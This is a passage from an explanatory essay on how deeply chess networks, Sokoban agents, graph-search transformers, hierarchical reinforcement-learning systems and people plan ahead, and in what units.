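The altered square had the largest effect in early layers, the third move's square in middle layers and the first move's square in late layers, as we'd expect if Leela computes the third move before choosing the first. Part of how this information moves between squares is visible in Leela's *attention heads*. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in total. In one late head, the weight from the third move's square to the first move's square was often the largest. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

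Other attention heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. In 60 per cent of the longer puzzles, this lowered the log odds of Leela's top move by at least 1.5. Leela therefore seems to compute what the piece could do after it lands.

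These results are good evidence that Leela plans in the thin sense, meaning that consequences it computes at decision time help determine its choice. They don't show how often it plans this way in ordinary games. The puzzle selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

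Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how much further the signal reaches. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's square also affected the choice of first move. A probe for the seventh move did only somewhat better than on a random network, so that move was near the limit. The opponent makes the even-numbered moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The head that carries information back from the third move also did so from the fifth and seventh. It responded to the pattern of landing squares wherever it occurred in the sequence, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several distances.

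Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play at a time, so their results left open whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz examined 609 puzzles in which Leela did not clearly favor either of two first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if Leela compares the two lines, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The role of the opponent's replies is also unclear, because probes could read them from the activations but patching their squares had little direct effect.

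Leela therefore looks ahead by up to four of its own decisions using 15 serial layers, though the signal for the fourth is weak. Each decision is a single move, the smallest unit in chess.

### When the network overrules its own look-ahead

Leela sometimes finds the right move through look-ahead and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out a choice of move after each layer by switching off the contributions of later layers. Play improved quickly over the first few layers and then slowly, reaching a rating of 1,117 after 12 layers. The last three layers, in which information about the third move reaches the first move's square, added more than 1,100 points.

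In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated the earlier tests on them, and still found look-ahead. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the single weight between the third and first moves lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the look-ahead was supporting the right move, but not strongly enough for the final layer to favour it.

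About 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually preferred a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering led Leela to solve 519 that it had failed before, but also to fail 129 that it had solved before.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates Leela's training targets, it favoured the winning move in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so training did not encourage this caution in these positions. A preference for safe play that works well in most games probably carried over to positions where it was wrong. Finding look-ahead in a network's activations is therefore not enough to predict its moves.

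### A network that plans while it plays

In Sokoban, one wrong push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such problems called *DRC* (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). It learns from rewards alone and, unlike MuZero, has no tree search and no separate network for predicting the results of actions.

The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation in series. Each run is called a *tick*. The layers are *convolutional*, meaning they update each square of the board using the squares around it. They also receive a summary of the whole board. Unlike Leela's network, DRC keeps its internal state from one action to the next, so it can continue a calculation over many actions.

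Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the next box would leave it, or that no box would leave it again. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes that used the raw board, so they weren't computing the plan themselves.

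Bush and colleagues drew each prediction as an arrow to map the intended routes, and could watch the map change from tick to tick. In one level, a short route appeared first, but it was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. In another, the plan for a box switched to a different target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with many parts growing at once. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent to follow a different plan by editing the activations behind the arrows.

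Their interventions used simple levels designed by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on hard levels with a copy of DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. They also tried to read other parts of a possible plan. The accuracy scores below are *F1 scores*, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

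| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the agent's direction was fairly accurate, but changing what it measured rarely changed the agent's behaviour. Changing box directions worked more often, and some of the failures occurred because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously get a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent.

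The last two rows concern the size of the plan's steps. In Sokoban, a natural large step would be "take this box to that target", which could cover dozens of actions. Probes could partly predict the next box and target, but interventions using those probes had little effect. The network may represent such choices in a way that linear probes miss, but the plan shown to control its behaviour consists of pushes from one square to the next.

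The probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 time steps before they happened. The test left out the first five steps of each level, when the network's plan was still forming, so the network had already run at least 45 layers in series before the first prediction tested.

### Extra thinking time

DRC plans better when it has more time. Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the same board several times before letting it act. Six of these thinking steps, which add 54 layers in series, increased its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it tended to place its first box about four steps too early when it had none, sometimes blocking the way for the other boxes. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly.

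DRC therefore also plans in the thick sense, because it can use extra time to choose better actions without changing its weights.

The trained network also takes extra computing time when it isn't given any. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other levels. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When they trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still, the agent often waited instead of walking. Training seems to have favoured this pacing because a longer calculation before the first push gains more reward than the extra steps lose.

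DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per action, also had a plan. The plan improved with thinking time but was less accurate about distant moves. Unlike DRC(3,3), the network did not get better at solving levels with longer solutions when given extra time. Because it runs its layer again at each action, its plan may come from more than one pass through that layer.

A comparison network without memory, which had to compute its plan from scratch at every action, shows how much of a plan fits into a single forward pass. It had nine blocks of layers and about 3 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3). A probe that combined activations from all its layers predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80 per cent accuracy. But the network solved only 59 per cent of medium levels, compared with 77 per cent for DRC(3,3). The evidence for its plan comes from a probe, so it is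 weaker than the evidence for DRC.

### How DRC extends a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of DRC(3,3) to explain how the network builds these routes. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which stores one number for every square. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers counted 59 channels that hold parts of a route. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

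The plan starts with short pieces of route beside the boxes and targets. At each tick, the network's weights extend the pieces by a few squares, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. One set of weights continues a route in a straight line and a weaker set turns it, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

If a route runs into a wall, the channels take negative values there. The weights that extend a route also pass these values back along it, which removes the last part and lets another route take over. When two routes from the same box remain possible, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. The shorter route is usually the one left because it connects the box to its target in fewer ticks.

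This procedure has elements of a learned model, because the weights represent where each push would take a box. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that works from both ends in parallel. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that DRC assigns values to complete plans and picks the best. They later found that routes compete, which is closer to comparing plans, but this happens square by square, without a separate estimate of how good each plan is.

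Nine layers can support a plan that covers 50 time steps because DRC extends routes for several boxes at the same time, from both ends, and keeps them for the next action instead of starting again. It can therefore compute a plan in fewer serial steps than the plan has moves, even though each move is still elementary.

When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards, it solved long zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much thinking time it had. In the later study, they strengthened the weights that extend a route by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board. Some of its failures on large boards may therefore come from routes that fade with distance, which more thinking time can't fix.

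### Finding paths through graphs

Small transformers that find paths through graphs are easier to analyse than game-playing networks because researchers know what each intermediate result should be. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 trees. A tree is a graph whose branches never rejoin, so each node has only one parent. This makes planning backwards from the goal simpler than planning forwards, which requires choosing a branch at every fork.

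The network learned to work backwards from the goal. It first gathers the information about each edge at the node where the edge ends, which links every node to its parent. It can then follow these links towards the start, one edge per layer. With six layers, the network can reach the start from goals up to five edges away.

For more distant goals, the network also climbs from several other nodes in parallel, producing separate pieces of path that a later layer can use to find the next step. If the pieces don't reach far enough, the network makes an informed guess. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with interventions as well as correlations. The network can search about five edges ahead along a single chain, and further when the parallel pieces happen to connect.

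A method that joins paths instead of climbing them can reach much further. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues found that their trained transformers store, at each node, information about which other nodes they can reach from it. Each layer can then merge these sets. If A can reach D, and D can reach G, a layer that combines the two sets records that A can reach G:

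new *R(a)* = union of *R(b)* over all *b* in *R(a)*

Here *R(a)* is the set of nodes that *a* is known to reach, including *a* itself. This is the doubling method from the row of 64 cells, with a set of reachable nodes instead of a table of distances. If the first layer covers paths of one edge, six layers could reach 32 edges ahead, compared with five edges for a network that climbs one edge per layer. A proof in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also uses this method of joining two shorter paths.

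The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained learned to merge paths only when the training examples were well chosen. The networks had difficulty with larger graphs, and neither making them bigger nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved this. Path merging accounted for almost all the examples the researchers analysed, but they say the networks may also use other shortcuts.

Merged paths come closer to large steps than anything in Leela or DRC, since a single stored fact can cover 8 or 16 edges. But the network must rebuild them for every new graph, whereas an agent can reuse an option it has already learned.

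## Can networks learn larger steps to plan with?

Leela plans in single chess moves, and DRC plans in pushes from one square to the next. To plan the trip to Berlin in four steps, a network would have to find useful large steps, such as driving to the airport, without a designer listing them. It would also have to predict where each step leads without simulating every second of it, and compare several steps by their predicted results when it decides. Few systems do all three.

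### Subgoals inside a network that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for large steps in networks that had learned only to predict what comes next. One of their test worlds is a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. An agent has to visit the colours in a set order, one move at a time, and the episode ends if it steps on a wrong one. Every order used in training joins three pairs from the list 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. A six-layer transformer learned to predict the next action and observation from recordings of expert agents. The recordings contained no rewards and did not mark which pair the agent was heading for.

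In the other world, a simulated four-legged robot walks between four colours, and a recurrent network controls its eight joints for up to 500 time steps.

Linear probes could partly decode the current pair from the transformer's activations in the grid world. Their accuracy rose from 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle layers, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four pairs. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because the first moves towards red are often also the first moves towards green. The probes' confidence increased as the agent's route made its destination clearer.

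Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use these activations to control behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix *U* that changes the activations *e* at one layer, leaving the network's own weights frozen:

*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

Switching on the right matrices in the right order let the network complete longer courses in orders it had never seen. This worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal near the output. This is probably because the later layers translate a subgoal into individual actions, so a change near the output comes too late.

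A constant setting inside the network can therefore produce a series of suitable moves, each based on the latest observation, much as an option's policy does. But in this experiment the researchers still named the subgoals and decided when to switch.

### Learning when to switch

A second network, the *metacontroller*, takes over both jobs. At each time step it proposes a code *z̃* of eight numbers, and a switch *β* between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to adopt:

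*zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁*

The switch *β* keeps the old code at 0 and replaces it with the new one at 1, so it works like an option's stopping rule. A small decoder turns the code into a matrix *U*.

During training, the metacontroller processes the whole recording before proposing codes, because the start of a walk often doesn't reveal its destination. The codes have to help the frozen network predict the recorded actions, but a penalty grows with the amount of information they carry. Sending one informative code per subgoal and keeping it incurs a smaller penalty than sending a new one at every step. The switch receives only past information, so it also works when there is no recording. Although training used no labels, *β* settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed.

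The codes worked in new situations, but not reliably enough for a planner to depend on them. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular colour, then inserted them partway through walks on other boards. This raised the share of walks that reached the colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a sequence of two colours that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Better codes may exist, since these came from random samples.

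Finding the steps depended on freezing the first network and using clean demonstrations. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together instead, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning. The first network could learn about subgoals from agents that made many random moves, but the metacontroller needed clean demonstrations, which recordings of people rarely provide.

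### Reinforcement learning over internal codes

The final test in the grid world was a course of 12 colours, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, twice as long as any training course. None of its five joins between pairs occurs in the training courses. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole course and nothing otherwise.

Standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of individual actions, started from the same pretrained network but did not succeed within a million episodes. It had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a course by random sampling, so it received almost no rewards to learn from. If an agent instead chose at random among the four pairs, and every walk succeeded, it would complete the six-pair course once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average.

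Kobayashi and colleagues' method, *internal RL*, treats the pretrained network as part of the environment. A small policy chooses a code, which stays in force until the switch fires, and then chooses another. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, with 30 runs in each. None of the alternatives, including CompILE, an earlier method for discovering large steps, learned the task within a million episodes. The robot's scores are relative to those of its expert teacher, which completed only 70 per cent of the test courses.

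This system clearly meets the first requirement, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker. The pretrained network predicts observations one time step ahead, but internal RL doesn't use those predictions to work out where a code would lead. The policy outputs each code directly, without explicitly comparing alternatives, so extra time can't improve its choice. It may contain some look-ahead, as Leela's network does, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test for this. They present their results as evidence that next-token predictors can form both abstractions and plans, but the evidence for abstractions is stronger.

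### Tree search over goals

Director, an earlier system from Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2022), also learns large steps but doesn't search over them. A *manager* network sets a new goal every eight time steps, and a *worker* network chooses the actions to reach it (Jiralerspong, Kondrup and colleagues, 2023, *Forecaster*). Director's learned model predicts the results of single actions and generates imagined experience for training. When the agent acts, the manager picks a goal directly.

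Forecaster adds a model that covers all eight steps at once:

*f*(state, goal) → (state eight steps later, reward collected on the way)

The manager proposes several goals, and the model predicts where the worker would end up after pursuing each one. The manager then proposes more goals from each predicted state, and so on for *m* levels. Forecaster follows the first goal on the most rewarding path and builds a new tree eight steps later. With five goals per state and three levels, the tree contains 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 predictions. Predictions on the same level don't depend on one another, so the longest chain has three calls to the model and covers 24 time steps.

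Forecaster's design meets all three requirements, but the evidence for its performance is limited. It was tested on mazes that a four-legged robot navigates using a first-person camera. Forecaster learned about as well as Director in a small maze and needed less experience than Director in a medium-sized one. An agent trained in the small maze also learned the medium one faster if it kept its eight-step model along with its manager and worker. Jiralerspong and colleagues left the effect of tree size to future work.

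### Skills with predictable outcomes

Forecaster has to model whatever its worker happens to do. Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, trained the steps themselves to be easy to predict. Their system, SPlaTES, identifies each skill by two or three numbers, *a*, and runs it for a fixed number of time steps. It also compresses the situation into an abstract state *s*, which in the robot mazes has only two numbers. The skills learn to maximise the *mutual information* between the choice of skill and the state *s′* where it ends:

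*I(s′; a | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, a)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the skills as a group lead to many different places, and the second is low when each skill leads to one place reliably. Suppose there are four equally likely skills. If each leads to its own corner of a room, they are useful for planning, and the score is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If they all lead to the same corner (0 − 0) or each leads to a random corner (2 − 2), they are no use for planning, and the score is 0.

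A skill takes account of where it started and how long it has been running, so it can correct errors on the way. When Gürtler and Martius gave the robot a hard push, SPlaTES brought it back towards the predicted position. An earlier method, whose skills control only one time step at a time, left it off course. Removing information about the starting point and elapsed time from the skills reduced performance in one maze by about 45 per cent.

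To plan, SPlaTES samples many sequences of skills, scores each one with its abstract model, and samples new sequences similar to the best. It repeats this several times, executes the first skill, and plans again. This process refines whole plans at once, unlike Forecaster's tree search, but both methods compare predicted outcomes before the agent acts.

Planning during training also helped SPlaTES find useful skills. When Gürtler and Martius trained the skills first and added planning afterwards, the success rate was low. However, the system needs frequent rewards, such as a score for getting closer to the goal, to learn which parts of the situation matter. Its skills are also somewhat cautious, because each one has to end in a position from which any other could begin.

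### Counting the calls for one decision

In the robot mazes, each SPlaTES skill lasts 50 time steps. The longest horizon that Gürtler and Martius report is 1,400 steps, so one imagined plan takes

1,400 ÷ 50 = 28 calls to the abstract model in series

A model that simulates one action at a time would need 1,400 calls. SPlaTES can evaluate plans in parallel, but its rounds of refinement must run one after another. If it used five rounds, a decision would take 140 calls in series instead of 7,000. The agent also replans only once every 50 steps, so total high-level planning over an episode falls by a factor of 50², or 2,500.

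This count leaves out the work within each skill, where the policy that moves the robot's joints does its own short-range planning at every time step. But that work does not lengthen the chain of predictions about the maze.

Even 28 calls may be too many for a single forward pass. If each call took three layers, imagining one plan would take 84 layers, more than three times the number in the smallest Gemma 3. SPlaTES avoids this limit by running its model in an explicit loop. It therefore shows that learned large steps can shorten a search, but not that a network would carry out such a search internally.

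### Searching over a vocabulary of movements

In *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn short stretches of movement into discrete codes, so that a planner can search over them as it would over moves in a board game. Their system, I-TAP, learns from recordings of simulated robots. It represents each *macro-action*, a fixed number of consecutive actions, by a short stack of codes. The first code roughly describes the macro-action, and each later code refines that description. Three codes from a list of 100 allow a million combinations, so the list can stay small.

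A transformer then learns which codes tend to follow which. This gives I-TAP a set of plausible macro-actions and predictions of their outcomes. The transformer also processes the recent history, which can reveal hidden conditions such as an unusually heavy load. At decision time, I-TAP runs a Monte Carlo tree search over the codes, so it meets all three requirements. However, a designer still fixes the length of the macro-actions.

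I-TAP first builds a tree of likely macro-actions and outcomes, processing many branches in parallel and storing the results. It then searches the stored tree, whereas MuZero calls its network in each simulation. The number of serial network calls therefore grows mainly with the number of levels in the tree, not the number of simulations. With macro-actions of three time steps, four levels reach 12 steps ahead. Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025) had tried the same idea in a predecessor, L-MAP, described in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*. In that work, preparing the tree in advance gave better performance with less delay than ordinary tree search.

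### How long should an agent commit to a step?

The size of the steps in a plan doesn't have to match how long the agent acts before planning again. I-TAP plans with whole macro-actions but carries out only the first action before replanning. SPlaTES keeps its chosen skill for 10 or 50 time steps, though the skill responds to new observations throughout.

Taking several actions without observing in between is riskier. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to choose how many actions to carry out before its next observation. At each decision, the model outputs eight actions, and a separate part of the network chooses whether to execute the first one, two or four of them, or all eight. In Sokoban, the agent may make only six decisions per level, so it runs out if it always observes after one action. But if it always executes four actions, it may get a box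 stuck in a corner on the third, before it can observe again.

| Success rate | Sliding Puzzle | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Learned number of actions | 60.9% | 35.9% |
| Best fixed number, same network | 45.3% | 32.8% |
| Best fixed number, before reinforcement learning | 48.4% | 34.4% |

The gain in Sliding Puzzle, where the player slides tiles into order, is substantial, but the gain in Sokoban is too small to show much. All the puzzle scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 levels, where 3.1 percentage points would be two levels. The network before reinforcement learning came within one level of the final result. Flexible commitment did reduce the average number of moves in Sokoban, from 40.4 with the best fixed number in the same network to 30.1.

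In both puzzles, the model committed to more actions near the goal than far from it, perhaps because the last few moves are easier to predict. Simply asking a model to choose how many actions to commit to gave mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra scored 57.8 per cent in Sokoban when it chose, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best fixed number tested. In a set of short science tasks, it scored 46.3 per cent when it chose and 58.2 per cent with the best fixed number.

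PACE learns sequences of actions and how far to rely on them, but it has no separate model of where a sequence leads and doesn't compare alternative sequences. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses predicted outcomes to decide how many actions to execute before planning again. While putting a mug in a microwave, the controller executed only four actions before replanning because its predicted futures began to diverge after the fourth step. Later, the predictions agreed for the whole ten-action sequence, so it executed all ten.

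### Do larger steps help with learning or with deciding?

An agent with larger steps may perform better even if it doesn't plan further ahead. It explores more widely, because a random series of skills takes a robot further than a random series of joint movements. It can also learn more easily which choices led to a reward, because it makes fewer. Kobayashi and colleagues' robot needs about four choices of code for its test course, compared with as many as 500 individual actions. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the random error in the learning signal grows with the number of actions in standard reinforcement learning, but not when the agent learns over codes.

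One of their experiments separates these two effects, neither of which is evidence of deeper planning. They trained a version of the metacontroller that had to adopt a new code at every time step. This version began reinforcement learning with a high success rate, so the agent was exploring well, but the success rate did not improve. Keeping each code for longer therefore seems to have mattered most for learning from success.

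In a different test, Gürtler and Martius let SPlaTES learn a task and then trained an ordinary agent on its experience, so the new agent didn't have to discover good behaviour by itself. This agent plans a few single actions ahead and relies on a value function for the rest. It performed almost perfectly on a task where a robot arm lifts a block over a barrier, so SPlaTES's main advantage there was probably better exploration.

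In the mazes, the ordinary agent did much worse than SPlaTES despite having seen successful routes. In the largest maze, it reverted to heading straight for the goal and got stuck behind walls. Its discount factor was 0.995, which gives a reward 1,000 steps away less than 1 per cent of its original weight, but higher discount factors made learning less stable. SPlaTES planned over the whole episode with 50-step skills, so it did not need to learn the value of such distant rewards. This is good evidence that large steps helped with long-range decisions, although the ordinary agent might do as well with a better method for learning values.

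The most direct test is to keep a trained network fixed and change only how far it searches. Removing I-TAP's search leaves its network weights unchanged because the search runs on top of the trained networks. Luo and colleagues found that I-TAP did worse without the search, so its advantage didn't come only from better training. This comparison alone can't show how much of the benefit came from using macro-actions instead of single actions.

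## How deeply do people and animals plan, and in what units?

SPlaTES and I-TAP search over large, learned steps, but a program outside their networks runs the search. People also plan trips in large steps. They do so entirely inside the brain, though this network has slow parts that feed signals back to each other.

### A hundred steps in half a second

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew attention to these two facts in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, call the consequence the "hundred-step rule". If a neuron takes 5 milliseconds,

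500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds = 100 steps in series

The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. The brain must do them in about a hundred steps, using billions of neurons in parallel. Kokotajlo's rate of 100 steps a second would halve that number, but neither estimate is exact.

A step in a brain does more than a single simple operation in a circuit, because a neuron can have thousands of inputs. Counted the same way as Gemma 3's serial depth, a unit with 4,096 inputs needs 14 operations in series: one multiplication, 12 rounds of addition and one function. A hundred such steps make 1,400 operations, about a third of the upper bound of 4,490 for one forward pass of the smallest Gemma 3. This comparison is rough, since real neurons may do more than take a weighted sum, but it suggests that a quick human judgement and a forward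 pass have similar serial depths.

The rule limits half-second judgements rather than thinking in general, because the brain is recurrent. Neurons send signals back to neurons that influenced them earlier, so each step can build on the last for as long as the person keeps thinking. A minute of thought allows 12,000 steps. Even very fast judgements may involve some feedback. Neurons that respond to faces give most of their information within a few tens of milliseconds. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model of a memory network with feedback loops and argued that signals can go round a loop in that time, although it seems too short.

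The brain also has a limited number of neurons, about 100 billion. Feldman and colleagues point out that each eye sends signals from more than a million cells, so giving every line between two points on the retina its own neuron would take about 500 billion. The doubling method for finding routes has the same problem, because its table would need a trillion entries for a million places. A brain therefore can't always shorten a calculation by doing more of it in parallel. Planning in larger steps helps with both limits because it leaves fewer places to consider and fewer predictions to make in a row.

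### How many moves ahead do people look?

With more than half a second, people can run through possible futures, but researchers can't observe this directly. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used people's moves in a board game to estimate how far ahead they look. The game is harder than noughts and crosses and much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, far too many to search completely.

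Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of a player scores positions by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line. It then extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the new positions, and switches to another line if the first one now looks worse. It drops low-scoring branches and overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. The researchers fitted the model's settings to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the resulting tree, counting both players' moves.

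In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to, and versions without tree search did worse. The model's searches also partly predicted how long people took over a move (average correlation 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). This supports the model, because one that only imitated people's choices would not be expected to match their eye movements.

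The model fitted people best with a planning depth of four to six moves, two to three of them the player's own. Leela looked ahead a similar distance in a single forward pass, although researchers measured this very differently.

Van Opheusden and colleagues are cautious about the exact figure, which is higher than players' own accounts and earlier estimates suggest. The model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely. It also stops searching at a random point, often long after its decision has settled, whereas people probably stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. Adding a sensible stopping rule lowered the estimates.

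Estimates of how planning depth changes with practice are more reliable than estimates of absolute depth. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points in total. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, while slightly worse scoring of positions lowered ratings by about seven points. Depth also increased by nearly one move over 100 games among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

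In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With 20 seconds, they looked about 0.6 moves further ahead than with 5, but they didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. Depth alone is therefore not a good measure of how well someone plans.

### Recognition and calculation in chess

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong chess players calculate further ahead or recognise good moves. Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing a position from memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon later found that people were better at reconstructing legal positions than scrambled ones, and suggested that players store small patterns, or "chunks". On this view, skill is mostly amortised, because years of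 play have taught experts to recognise what they would otherwise have to calculate.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, to test whether slow calculation makes the difference between strong and weak players. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. If slow calculation made the difference, removing most of the thinking time would have changed the players' ranking a great deal.

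This is strong evidence that slow-chess skills carry over to fast chess, but weaker evidence that those skills consist of recognition. In a game of 40 moves, five minutes leaves 7.5 seconds per move, or 1,500 neural steps. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to* cites a 2016 study by Chang and Lane, who found that speed-chess players make most moves very quickly and spend considerable time on the important ones. Someone who calculates well in a slow game may also calculate faster than others in a fast one.

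Burns also found that blitz reduced the differences between players, but less so among stronger players, as expected if they rely more on recognition. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, concluded instead that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. In both online games and world championship matches, they found that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time.

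They also questioned a favourite example of the other side, Garry Kasparov's good play against several opponents at once, with little time for each. He played about 100 rating points below his normal level in those games. That drop would have taken him from first to about tenth place in the world, though some researchers called it slight.

Results from four-in-a-row suggest that recognition and calculation support each other. Better players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that these players can evaluate a position faster, and so examine more positions in the same time and search more deeply.

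### What can a choice reveal about a plan?

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* and say that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess. The main difficulty is that planning cannot be observed directly. Researchers usually fit a model to people's choices and judge it by how well it predicts those choices, but different processes can lead to the same choice.

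The *two-step task*, an influential experiment on human planning, is designed to distinguish planning from habit. Suppose a player chooses between two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and rarely to a blue one, and the right door does the opposite. In each room, the player chooses again and may win money. Now suppose the player takes the left door, ends up in the blue room, and wins. A player who acts from habit will choose the left door again because a reward followed that choice, while a player who plans will choose the right door because it is more likely to lead back to the blue room.

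People's choices fall between these two patterns, which researchers first took as evidence that people combine habit with planning. Later work weakened the evidence for both, because a more sophisticated form of habit learning can produce choices that look planned, and a planner with mistaken beliefs about how the task works can make choices that look habitual.

Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe *plan-until-habit*, in which a person simulates a few steps and then uses a value learned from experience to estimate everything after them. MuZero's search works the same way, so a far-sighted choice doesn't prove deep planning.

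Other experiments measure how people save effort. In one, people had to take losses to reach larger gains, and they tended to stop considering a path once it led to a large loss. In another, *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people watched discs of different sizes move down a screen and traced the path with the largest total size. Snider and colleagues calculated that each extra step of depth more than doubles the work of adding up every possible path. People who looked further ahead replanned less often, as if they could do only a fixed amount of computation per step.

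People also choose how long to think. A study of 12.5 million online chess games used a chess program to estimate how much the move in each position would improve with deeper search. Players spent more time on positions where deeper search would help more, and this tendency was stronger in better players. A network that always makes one forward pass can't vary its computation in this way.

### Planning in lines instead of stations

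These studies measure depth in units the researchers chose, either moves or discs. *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues, 2016) investigates which units people use themselves. Participants learned the map of an imaginary underground railway with four coloured lines. Two days later, they travelled through it in a brain scanner without the map or the colours. At each station they saw its name and their destination, and pressed a key to go north, south, east or west. Journeys took 5.5 key presses on average.

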